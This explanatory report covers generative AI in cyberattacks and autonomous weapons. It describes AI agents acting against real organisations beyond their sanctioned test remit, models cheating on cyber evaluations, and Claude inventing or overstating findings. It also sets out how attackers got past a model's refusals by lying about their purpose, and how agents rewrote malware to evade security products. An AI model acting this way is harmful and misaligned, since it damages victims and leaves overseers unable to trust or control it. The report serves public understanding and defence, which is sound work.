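# Generative AI in hacking campaigns and autonomous weapons: the risks and the case for oversight

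## What does it mean for generative AI to steer a hacking campaign or a weapon?

A generative AI system is a model that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, code or images on request, together with the product built around it. Most people know these systems as chatbots like ChatGPT. By 2026, hackers were using them to carry out parts of real intrusions, and armed forces were using them to turn spoken orders into drone commands and to help choose targets. Other people were using them to write drone software.

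The decisions left to people depend on the AI system's job in the operation, which can be anything from explaining a manual to picking the next victim.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers a question and leaves the rest to the reader. An AI agent pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or other software. A guide for developers from the US company behind the Claude models, Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, has a deflating description of agents: they are typically "just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of model inside a chatbot.)

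An AI agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal and a list of tools, then writes a request to use one of them, such as a command for the command line. Ordinary software runs the command and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. The loop repeats until the agent completes the task, hits an obstacle and hands over to a person, or reaches a preset limit on the number of rounds. Errors can compound because each step builds on the last. The loop is the same whatever the task, so an agent looking for a software flaw to fix goes through much the same steps as one looking for a flaw to break in through. This is why specialists call the technology "dual-use".

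The software that runs the cycle is called the agent framework. It connects one or more models to their tools, stores information they will need later and divides the work among them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of research on general-purpose AI, calls it "scaffolding". Anthropic tells developers that many designs take only a few lines of code, so it would be hard to prevent misuse by controlling frameworks.

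Orchestration means splitting a job into parts, assigning the parts to agents or machines, and using the results to choose the next step. A person can do this, and so can conventional code if a programmer knows the steps in advance. In the design that Anthropic calls "orchestrator-workers", a central model breaks the task down, delegates the pieces to other models and combines what they return. Because nobody has to foresee the pieces, this design suits jobs such as exploring an unfamiliar computer network.

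### Adviser, executor, orchestrator

An AI system acting as an adviser answers questions. A hacker might ask what a newly published software flaw makes possible, or a drone unit's planner might ask how wind and cold will shorten a flight. Either person can ignore the answer and could often have found it in a manual.

An executor performs a step that someone else has chosen. In a hacking campaign, it writes a program the hacker has described or sorts a large set of stolen files. With drones, it takes a spoken order, such as "send two aircraft to the bridge and film it," and turns it into commands the aircraft can follow. Its mistakes have direct effects, but the damage is usually limited to that step.

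An AI system steers an operation in the full sense only when it acts as an orchestrator, which receives the objective and works out the steps. If the target is a company's network, the orchestrator sends one agent to map the machines and another to check them for known flaws, then uses their findings to decide where to continue the attack. To watch a stretch of coast, it divides the area among six drones, moves one when a boat appears and rearranges the others to cover the gap.

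The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, says that people still did most of the orchestrating in cyberattacks. They set the strategy, divided the operation into manageable pieces and stepped in when the AI system went wrong, typically by issuing irrelevant commands or losing track of the state of the operation. The report describes no known real attack that AI ran from end to end, but it cites one that was largely automated. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort in an intrusion, with people intervening only at critical decision points. Because that percentage measures effort, people may still have made most of the important decisions.

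A weapon can be autonomous with no generative AI on board. For example, a model can act as an executor during development by writing a drone's flight software. The drone then flies on that conventional code, without the model.

### Two kill chains

Armed forces call the sequence from finding a target to acting on it a "kill chain". A common version is "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". In Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), finding a target means identifying a person, vehicle or building and learning enough to know why it matters, and fixing it means establishing where it is at a particular time. Computer security specialists have borrowed the term for cyberattacks. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists six steps for these, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective,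 which match the military steps only roughly.

| | Cyberattack | Military strike | What people have traditionally decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking | Reconnaissance | Find | Whom or what to go after |
| Pinning down | Identifying vulnerabilities | Fix, track | Whether the information is good enough to act on |
| Preparing | Developing the attack | Target | Which means to use, and whether to attack at all |
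| Acting | Executing the attack | Engage | When to go ahead |
| Afterwards | Maintaining access, carrying out the objective | Assess | What to steal or destroy; whether to strike again |

Armed forces automated much of the military chain long before language models, starting near its end. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, lists the functions that machines took over: tracking and identifying possible targets, pointing them out to operators, ranking the selected ones, timing the shot and homing in. Some weapons eventually performed all of these functions after a person fired them. Finding and fixing targets took longer to change because they took so much of skilled analysts' time, and language models now help most with these two steps.

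The moment of decision is also harder to locate than the table suggests. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes a series of interdependent decisions by many people. Force is used during the mission, but the decision to use it may go back to a target list, or to the goals commanders set before anyone drew up a list. A person who approves the last step may be approving choices that software shaped much earlier.

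At least in principle, people can still prevent much of the harm from a hack after the break-in, whereas they can't recall a missile that has hit. Much of the harm from an intrusion comes later, when the attacker steals or destroys something, and someone who notices the break-in before then can still stop it.

### In, on and out of the loop

Three phrases describe how closely people are involved in a system's actions. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to approve each action. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, no one is involved once the system is running. The US Congressional Research Service treats this last phrase as another name for full autonomy.

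The same machine can switch between these settings. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the US Patriot air-defence missile system, which has a manual mode, where the operator decides whether to engage a target, and an "auto-fire" mode, where the system engages by itself. The mode depends on configuration and orders.

The same phrases apply to a hacking agent. Its user can approve every command, watch the commands run and stop the agent if necessary, or leave it unattended. The second option deserves some suspicion in both fields, because someone who supervises software that acts faster than they can read has the formal power to stop it but perhaps little practical chance of using that power well.

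### Two definitions of an autonomous weapon

Countries have not agreed on a definition. The two that matter most here come from the US military and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation mandated by the Geneva Conventions to protect people in war.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the 2012 version said "human operator", but dropping "human" changes little because the directive's glossary defines an operator as a person. A weapon still counts as autonomous if operators can override it. It is semi-autonomous if it engages only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has selected. The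 classification matters within the Pentagon because many autonomous weapons need senior officials' approval.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same words, as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention after activation. It adds that sensors pick up something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape or movement, that matches a generalised "target profile", and the match triggers the strike. The user therefore does not know in advance exactly who or what the weapon will hit, or precisely when and where.

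Neither definition depends on AI. A landmine meets the ICRC's definition because it explodes when something presses on it, without anyone choosing the victim. The directive excludes mines. It also excludes "cyberspace capabilities", so it doesn't cover a military hacking agent, however autonomous the agent is.

The two definitions also seem to differ on groups of targets. Suppose an operator sends a munition against a particular formation of tanks and the munition picks which tank to hit. Under the Pentagon directive, a specific formation can count as a selected target, so the weapon can count as semi-autonomous. The ICRC would probably call it autonomous, since its list of existing autonomous weapons includes sensor-fused munitions, which find and strike vehicles in this way. The definitions agree when a person has already picked a single target. On current Ukrainian attack drones, as Anthropic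 describes them, the operator locks onto the target and onboard software flies the last few hundred metres. Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition and, on that function alone, not an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's.

### Systems that only recommend

A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* explains that such systems combine sources like satellite images, social media posts and mobile phone signals to produce analyses, predictions and recommendations. Decision-support systems fall outside both definitions because they do not apply force. Under the directive, even a weapon whose software points out and ranks targets is still semi-autonomous as long as the operator decides which targets to select.

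Blanchard and Bruun explain that an autonomous weapon executes a decision to attack, so if it mistakes a civilian for a soldier, it attacks the civilian unless something intervenes. If decision-support software makes the same mistake, the civilian is harmed only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

Critics doubt that this person is much of a barrier. People tend to rely on a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias, and stress makes this worse. The ICRC warns that someone who launches an attack solely on such output has become "a human rubber stamp". Villar (2026), in *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line*, questions on similar grounds whether a human signature on the strike is enough of a safeguard. Article 36, a British campaign group, wants rules to stop AI-driven systems from being the main basis for life-and-death decisions.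 It also argues for "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons, which requires a person to understand the system, its target and its setting well enough to decide and to answer for the result. *Designing Lawful Military AI*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that armed forces are fielding decision-support systems without the engineering discipline they apply to conventional weapons.

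The ICRC thinks that careful use of AI could help commanders obey the law and spare civilians, and it does not want armed forces to give these tools up. Some forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties before an attack. The distinction between advising and attacking is sound when the person who approves a target has the time, the independent information and the authority to refuse it. An operator who has seconds per target and no information except what is on the screen is close to a human on the loop, however the system is officially classified.

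### Why consider hacking and weapons together

Speed is one thing they share. Anthropic gave its models bundles of simulated social media posts and asked which accounts belonged to the same person and who was worth an investigator's attention. An analyst would need about two and a half hours to read a typical bundle of 37,000 words. One model, Claude Mythos Preview, delivered a full assessment in 11 minutes. Anthropic treats the results as a comparison between models rather than a forecast of performance in the field, but the difference in time is large enough to be significant despite that limitation.

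Expertise is another. Anthropic argues that high cost has protected most people from being tracked down more than secrecy has, because the data exist but few analysts have the skill to connect them. A shortage of skill has similarly limited hacking, but underground markets already sell ready-made AI tools to people who could not build their own.

Responsibility is also hard to assign in both fields. The company that trained the model, the programmer who built the framework, the user who set the goal and the officer who approved the result can each blame the others. The ICRC insists that the law binds people, not machines, but this doesn't settle which people are responsible.

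Hacking campaigns and weapons also differ in their effects, their material needs and the law that usually applies. A weapon exists to apply physical force, often lethal. Most intrusions cause a loss of data, money or services, although an attack on a hospital or a power grid can kill. Weapons need hardware, and a model can write guidance code but cannot supply an airframe or explosives. Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing to remain an important constraint for now. Hacking needs little more than a computer and a connection. International humanitarian law covers both cyber operations and autonomous weapons in armed conflict, as the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* explains, but most hacking happens outside war and is a matter for the criminal courts.

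### Who is in control when things go wrong

People may misuse a model they didn't build. If they use it through a company's service, the company can monitor requests, block some of them and close accounts. It can do none of this with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The open-weight models from Chinese developers that Anthropic tested trailed the best closed models, but they showed what Anthropic calls a "concerning" ability to identify targets and improve weapons.

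A state may also use AI deliberately, without any break-in, and the dispute is then over which uses it should allow itself. In February 2026 the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's refusal to let its products be used for fully autonomous weapons or the mass surveillance of US citizens. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) takes the decision as a sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty on such weapons. A government could reply that elected officials, not a supplier, should set military policy.

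An agent may also exceed its instructions, so that nobody intended the harm. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking abilities of new models, and on 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine test. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, they had found agents taking sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and had switched off some of their safety filters, as it does in such tests to learn what a model can do.

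## How have attackers used AI agents to run hacking campaigns?

The agents in AISI's test targeted outsiders without anyone telling them to. In the campaigns below, someone wanted the break-in and had a use for whatever the agents stole. It is unclear in each case how much of the work that person still had to do.

### GTG-1002, the first large case

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic found that someone was using Claude to spy on companies and governments. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed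 "a handful" of successful intrusions.

The attackers had built an agent framework in which Claude both assigned tasks and carried them out. A person entered a target. Agents then mapped the target's network, looked for flaws and wrote exploits (code that uses a flaw to gain access), working on several targets in parallel, before stopping to produce a report. Once a person had approved the attack, the agents broke in, collected passwords and access keys, and worked out which systems each one opened. A person had to approve again before the agents used those credentials to go deeper into the network, and once more before they took data out. Between those two approvals, the agents searched databases and sorted the contents by their value to an intelligence service. They also kept detailed records so that one operator could take over from another. Anthropic has evidence that the group later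 passed its access to other teams.

Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with hacking campaigns. The attackers got around this training by lying to the model about who they were and what the work was for.

The 80 to 90 percent figure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* comes from this intrusion and is Anthropic's estimate of AI's share of the tactical work. In one worked example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a way in and using it, while a person spent two to ten minutes reading the findings and approving the attack. In another, stealing a database took Claude two to six hours and a person five to twenty minutes. That comes to two or three minutes of human attention for each hour of machine work. People still made the main decisions about whom to target, whether to attack and what to steal.

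Anthropic infers the split between human and AI work mainly from the traffic. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than anyone could type. This is good evidence that software was driving the model, but weaker evidence about how much planning people had done beforehand. It provides no evidence about any work they did outside Claude, which Anthropic could not see.

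Claude was also an unreliable hacker. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check every result, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This unreliability may partly explain why the attackers broke into only a handful of their 30 targets, though that is a guess.

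### The dispute over the evidence

Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* described a mixture of alarm and scepticism, with experts questioning how autonomous the operation had been. Jonathan Allon, a vice president at the security company Palo Alto Networks, called it a "bog standard attack" of a kind that Allon's colleagues see every day, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. Jeremy Kirk, an analyst at the threat intelligence company Intel 471, found the report "odd". The researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that the attackers were not inventing anything new. Others said that agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input and were little better at automating attacks than decades-old hacking tools.

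Critics are right that the attack's techniques were not new. According to Anthropic's own report, the attackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available security-testing software, and most of their own programming went into connecting it to Claude. But Anthropic's main claim was that the attack needed far fewer people, which is a change even when the techniques are ordinary.

The complaint about evidence was harder to answer because the 13-page report names no victims and lists none of the technical traces, such as network addresses, that another security company could look for in its own records. Outsiders therefore could not verify the figure of 80 to 90 percent.

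### Spies with a repair crew

Anthropic's next collection of cases, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It is easier to check than the earlier material because it gives technical traces for several of the operations.

One campaign was a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic labels GTG-20006. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operators to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. They were ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and arms companies.

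The operators used Claude at every stage. It helped to build target lists and set up phishing, which uses messages and fake pages to trick people into giving up access to their accounts. Under the operators' direction, it ran commands on victims' computers, and it extracted and organised hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Agents also checked whether security products had begun to recognise the group's malicious programs, and rewrote and rebuilt any that were recognised until the products no longer detected them. Defenders have long relied on forcing attackers to replace their tools each time the old ones become known. Anthropic argues that AI could shift this burden to defenders, "at least in theory", but its cases do not show how often the agents succeeded in evading detection.

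The group stole more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from one North African government agency. It also copied mail records from at least eight organisations and took over the messaging accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials. The group repeatedly targeted drone technology. It copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built.

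People chose each target in this operation. Otherwise, they mostly adjusted the written instructions for the agents' routines, although some jobs, such as renewing stolen access and collecting files from victims' cloud storage, ran on a schedule without human involvement. The group had also broken into companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels in order to reach the guests' devices, a method Microsoft had described in a July 2026 report. Microsoft's report supports Anthropic's account of these intrusions, but not necessarily its account of how much Claude contributed to them.

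### Extortion at a general's distance

The criminals in the same report let the agents do more on their own. Anthropic describes several groups of suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing large sets of data and threatening to publish them unless the victim pays. One French-speaking operator used one pipeline to download 1.8 million mobile apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code, and another to collect software developers' access keys. These two pipelines provided the initial access for most of the operator's confirmed breaches.

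After that, agents did much of the work. An operator would give Claude a general goal, such as using a stolen password to get data from a set of companies. Claude would then examine the systems it found, write and run programs, report back and carry on until it had finished. Anthropic says that the operators very often did not understand the systems they were inside. In one case, an affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of the provider's customers. The affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. In another case, attackers used a single stolen token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

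The attackers stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to force the company to pay. They also reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They claimed they could control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but this claim rests only on their word, and extortionists have reason to exaggerate.

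The affiliates stole companies' keys for paid access to Claude and ran their own agents on those accounts, so some victims unknowingly paid for attacks on others. One stolen key worked for about three weeks.

The remaining cases involve less experienced people. A single French-speaking activist, using agents and stolen keys, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations in Europe and broke into at least 14 of them. The operators of a Chinese espionage campaign against about fifty organisations included two undergraduates, one of whom was interviewing for a job in offensive security. Their thirteen collection agents gathered military documents and other public material on a schedule, without anyone operating them.

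Anthropic cautions that people still made the decisions they cared about most, in particular whom to attack, how to make money from it and whether the results were any good. It also cautions that more autonomous operations were not necessarily more harmful, since several of the most serious break-ins came from operations in which a person directed every step. Anthropic concedes that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique, a point critics had already made about GTG-1002. The cases do not represent ordinary misuse, because Anthropic picked them for being notable.

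### Thousands of passwords in six hours

Google has a different view of the same period because its Mandiant unit investigates break-ins after victims call for help, so it sees attacks whichever company's model the attackers used. In April 2026, Sandra Joyce, a vice president at Google Threat Intelligence, said that fully agentic attacks on a mass scale were not yet common (Mitchell, 2026, *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*).

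In September, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an intrusion from the second quarter of the year by an attacker suspected of seeking money. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into one organisation's cloud systems, then built a set of agents there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and some written playbooks. The agents scanned for weak systems elsewhere, collected passwords and keys, and fixed their own errors without waiting for an operator. In under six hours they had thousands of credentials belonging to other organisations.

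According to CyberInsider, Google's researchers thought the techniques were unremarkable but the speed and independence were significant. Their assessment nearly settles the argument about novelty, and Google has no stake in defending Anthropic's report. The researchers also found that a suspected Chinese espionage group had used Google's Gemini model to design an agent for the early stages of an intrusion, but never got beyond trying to build it.

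Google still did not describe any of this as fully autonomous, but the two outlets report its reservation differently. SiliconANGLE reported that Google had seen no fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. CyberInsider reported that it had seen none that both discovered and exploited zero-days, which are flaws that attackers know of before the software's maker has a fix. The second statement is much narrower, and the difference became important two months later.

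### Reading the attackers' own files

Two campaigns from the summer of 2026 come with better evidence about the agents, because the attackers were careless.

In the first, the agent exposed the operation by starting a file server that made its working folder accessible from the internet. Researchers at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, read its session logs and configuration files. The logs show an agent, running mainly on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, looking for vulnerable systems, downloading published exploits and trying them out. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own*, a summary from the University of Texas at Austin's security operations centre (RSOC), adds that the apparently Chinese operator sent one instruction through a messaging app and then left the agent to work alone.

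The agent then chose whom to attack, and the log is the clearest public record of an agent doing so. It had been working on one kind of software, but noted that only 84 installations were online and that probably none were exploitable. So it compared how widely people used ten families of products, looked through recent exploits and switched to a more promising target. People kept this decision for themselves in nearly all of Anthropic's cases, but here the agent made it, on what looks like a sensible basis. The log is not necessarily a list of victims, because an attempted exploit may fail and the agent itself estimated that probably none of its first targets were exploitable.

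In the second campaign, on 31 August, a probably Russian-speaking attacker used AI to write and test exploits for PaperCut, a program that schools and companies use to manage their printers. GreyNoise's *Agents Gone Wild* describes how the attacker practised on a private copy of a typical victim's network while a parallel process compiled lists of real targets. Hundreds of agents then compromised 440 servers in 48 countries, breaching 11 organisations in 26 seconds. The campaign breached 395 organisations in total (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations*), and nearly half of the servers belonged to educational bodies (Ticong, 2026, *AI-Orchestrated PaperCut Attack Compromises 440 Servers Across 48 Countries*).

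PaperCut had released emergency fixes four days earlier. SC Media reports that the attacker started from an empty workspace and broke into the first real victim just under four hours later. The flaws were already public and other attackers were using them, so the agents only had to turn a known flaw into a working attack before administrators updated their servers.

GreyNoise, which runs a network of decoy machines that attract attackers, had been watching the address behind this campaign since early July. A second security company, Blackpoint Cyber, found the attacker's files in an exposed folder. Its *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* lists among them research notes, comparisons of the software before and after the fix, several versions of the attack program, and records of which attempts had failed and why. It also mentions an interruption by the user, so a person was present for at least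 part of the time.

These files answer much of the November 2025 complaint about evidence. Two sets of investigators with no access to an AI company's traffic found agents carrying out long chains of steps by themselves, so nobody has to rely on the company's reading of that traffic. The files don't prove that Anthropic's figures for GTG-1002 were right, but they make it hard to maintain that agents can't do this kind of work, which was one of the sceptics' main reasons for doubting the report.

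### exploit_agent and the claim of a first

On 16 November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker: Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold* (2026) described a system that Google's researchers call exploit_agent. According to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026), Google's analysts believe this case is the first cyberattack that AI ran with no human in the loop at any stage.

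The system connects several agents and several language models, some of which run on the attackers' own machines. It monitors widely used web software for security updates. When an update appears, the agents compare the new code with the old, identify the flaw the update fixes, write an exploit for it and attack sites that have not yet updated. None of these steps needs human approval. Investigators also found programs for exploring a network after a break-in, guessing passwords and installing backdoors. One of these programs deleted rival hackers' backdoors.

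Google did not name a group or a state. It inferred that the attackers spoke Russian from Russian comments in the code, and that they had French targets in media, entertainment and education from data about victims on the attackers' server. The comments are modest evidence, since anyone can write them in any language.

In Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026), Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee carefully described the hacks as the first example that Google had identified of attackers using language models to automate the whole sequence of finding a vulnerability, writing the exploit and using it to get into organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, was even more cautious, describing a system "set up to go from" a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person steering each step.

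Both descriptions cover the steps between the fix and the break-in. People still had to build the system, give it access to AI models and decide what to do with the sites it opened. The concentration on French websites suggests that people also influenced the choice of targets. The software's makers had already found and fixed the flaws it used. In CyberInsider's version of Google's September reservation, the reservation still holds because exploit_agent does not discover zero-days, but in SiliconANGLE's version, Google went beyond it within ten weeks.

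The PaperCut attackers had done much the same thing in August, including comparing old code with new. With exploit_agent, nobody needs to start a project when a new fix comes out. The process runs continuously and can repeat for every update to every program on its list. Otto reports that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces. They may also fail often, but they cost so little to run that attackers can tolerate many failures. After the makers of the programming language PHP repaired two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, and most of them, probably written by AI, did not work.

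### How much people still did

The table lists the main cases from most to least human involvement. The order in the middle is rough because investigators rarely know what an operator was doing while away from the machine.

| Case | Account by | Who the attackers probably were | What people still did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006, to August 2026 | Anthropic | Russian state spies | Chose each target, directed intrusions, refined the agents' instructions | Theft of mail, drone software and identity records |
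| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Anthropic | Chinese state-sponsored group | Chose targets, approved each escalation | A handful of break-ins among about 30 targets |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, to August 2026 | Anthropic | Criminals seeking ransom | Set general goals, handled the extortion | Large data thefts, some reaching the victims' customers |
| PaperCut, August 2026 | GreyNoise, Blackpoint Cyber | Probably a Russian speaker | Set the project going, interrupted it at least once | 440 compromised servers |
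| Six-hour theft, second quarter of 2026 | SiliconANGLE | Criminal seeking money | Made the first break-in, set up the agents | Thousands of stolen credentials |
| Unit 42's case, July 2026 | Unit 42 | Apparently Chinese operator | Sent one instruction | Exploit attempts on targets the agent chose |
| exploit_agent, November 2026 | Otto | Russian speakers | Built and configured the system | Break-ins, with French websites as the apparent focus |

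The attackers' purpose is a better explanation than the date for how much control people kept in the operations in the table. A spy who wants particular documents from particular ministries has to choose with care, while a criminal after passwords can take whatever turns up and loses little by leaving the choice to software. The dates do not quite support a steady move away from human involvement, since several of these operations overlapped and the Russian spies who kept the most control were active well into 2026.

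Nearly all the organisations reporting these attacks have something to sell. Google published its November findings alongside *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), which promotes a Google security product that uses Gemini to defend against such attacks. GreyNoise and Blackpoint Cyber make their money by selling protection. Anthropic ended its account of GTG-1002 by urging security teams to try AI for defence. But Anthropic also has a reason not to publicise its cases, because each is an admission that criminals or spies got real use out of its product. Agreement between competing companies is stronger evidence than any single report.

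How these cases were discovered probably distorts the picture more than salesmanship does. Unit 42 and Blackpoint Cyber could read the attackers' files because a person or an agent had left them exposed, and the Russian comments behind Google's attribution came from one server. The table would miss more careful attackers and people who avoid the big AI companies. Anthropic sees only what passes through Claude, and SiliconANGLE reports that Google has seen signs of a suspected Chinese espionage group running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into.

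## How much does AI add to what attackers could already do?

There is no record of what the attackers in these campaigns would have achieved without AI. Researchers call the difference AI makes "uplift." To measure it properly, they would need to set similar attackers on similar targets, half with AI and half without, which nobody can do to real victims.

The available evidence is indirect. Controlled tests show what a model can do against a practice target, but criminals may achieve more or less with it. Studies of misuse show what people asked a model to do, though often not whether the attack worked. Counts of attacks and exploited flaws come closest to measuring harm, but a rising count doesn't show whether AI caused the rise.

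### A practice network with nobody guarding it

AISI's most realistic tests use cyber ranges, simulated networks that experts build with deliberate weaknesses. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The agent starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take it over entirely. AISI estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model usually gets ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

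In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish one of its cyber ranges. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished that range twice as often. The newer version also completed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which no earlier model had done, in three of ten attempts.

The newest published range results are in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, finished the range once. By late October, AISI had published no range results for any later model.

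| Model | Results published | Attempts completed at "The Last Ones" | Average steps, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | – |
| Best closed US models | July 2026 | 6 and 7 of 10 | 28.5 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 0 of 10 | 11 |
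| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 17 |

Kimi K3's single success matters because, as TechInformed reports, Moonshot later released the model's weights, so nobody can now withdraw it. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. It was still well behind the best closed models, especially at writing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the best models were able to run code of their own choosing in about 20 cases, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any.

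AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten for most of 2025. If that lag held, an open-weight model as capable as the first Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, but AISI warns that the lag cannot be used to predict whether open models can repeat such a large jump. Open-weight models are also cheaper. A full attempt at the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

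AISI measures the trend with shorter tasks. It estimates the longest task, measured by how long a human would take, that a model can complete four times out of five. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend too. Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the tests can no longer measure its limit.

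A serious limitation of these results is that the ranges have no active defenders or security software, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. The ranges also contain a working attack path, which a real network may not. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. AISI plans to add active defences.

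Cheating makes the scores harder to interpret. In July AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.6 Sol was the model most inclined to search the internet for solutions. Cheating can raise scores, but the limits on tokens can lower them, since AISI found that recent models would probably get further with a higher token limit.

The security-testing company Irregular avoided one of these problems by using real, current software with no planted flaws. Its study *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, done with OpenAI, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the process, Astra found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system that would let an attacker run commands on the server. It solved no challenges in the hardest category and had no success against fully hardened targets. In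 tests of avoiding detection it scored 52%, about the same as its predecessor's 51%.

### What 832 banned users asked for

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to match against ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the US non-profit MITRE. The sample therefore excludes misuse that left little trace and anyone Anthropic failed to catch.

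Most of these people wanted help with preparation. Of them, 560, or 67.3%, used Claude to develop malicious software. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a network. The typical banned user was thus doing something much less ambitious than GTG-1002 or the ShinyHunters affiliates, whose agents did a large part of their work after the break-in.

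However, the share of accounts that the researchers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Requests to develop tools became less common, while requests to look up the accounts on a system or extract data automatically became more common. This suggests that more users were already inside someone's network.

The rating combines the user's apparent threat, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm into a score from 0 to 100. It does not predict whether an attack will succeed, and someone who builds working malware but never uses it can still score highly. The researchers concede that better detection by Anthropic may explain part of the rise.

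Investigators have traditionally treated a wide range of methods as a sign of skill, because someone who could scout a network, break in, collect passwords and cover their tracks had probably practised for years or had capable colleagues. The median banned user asked Claude for help with 16 methods, which five years ago might have pointed to an experienced and well-funded group. The number of methods now correlates only weakly with the risk score (0.27, where 1 would be a perfect correlation), as does assessed technical skill (0.28).

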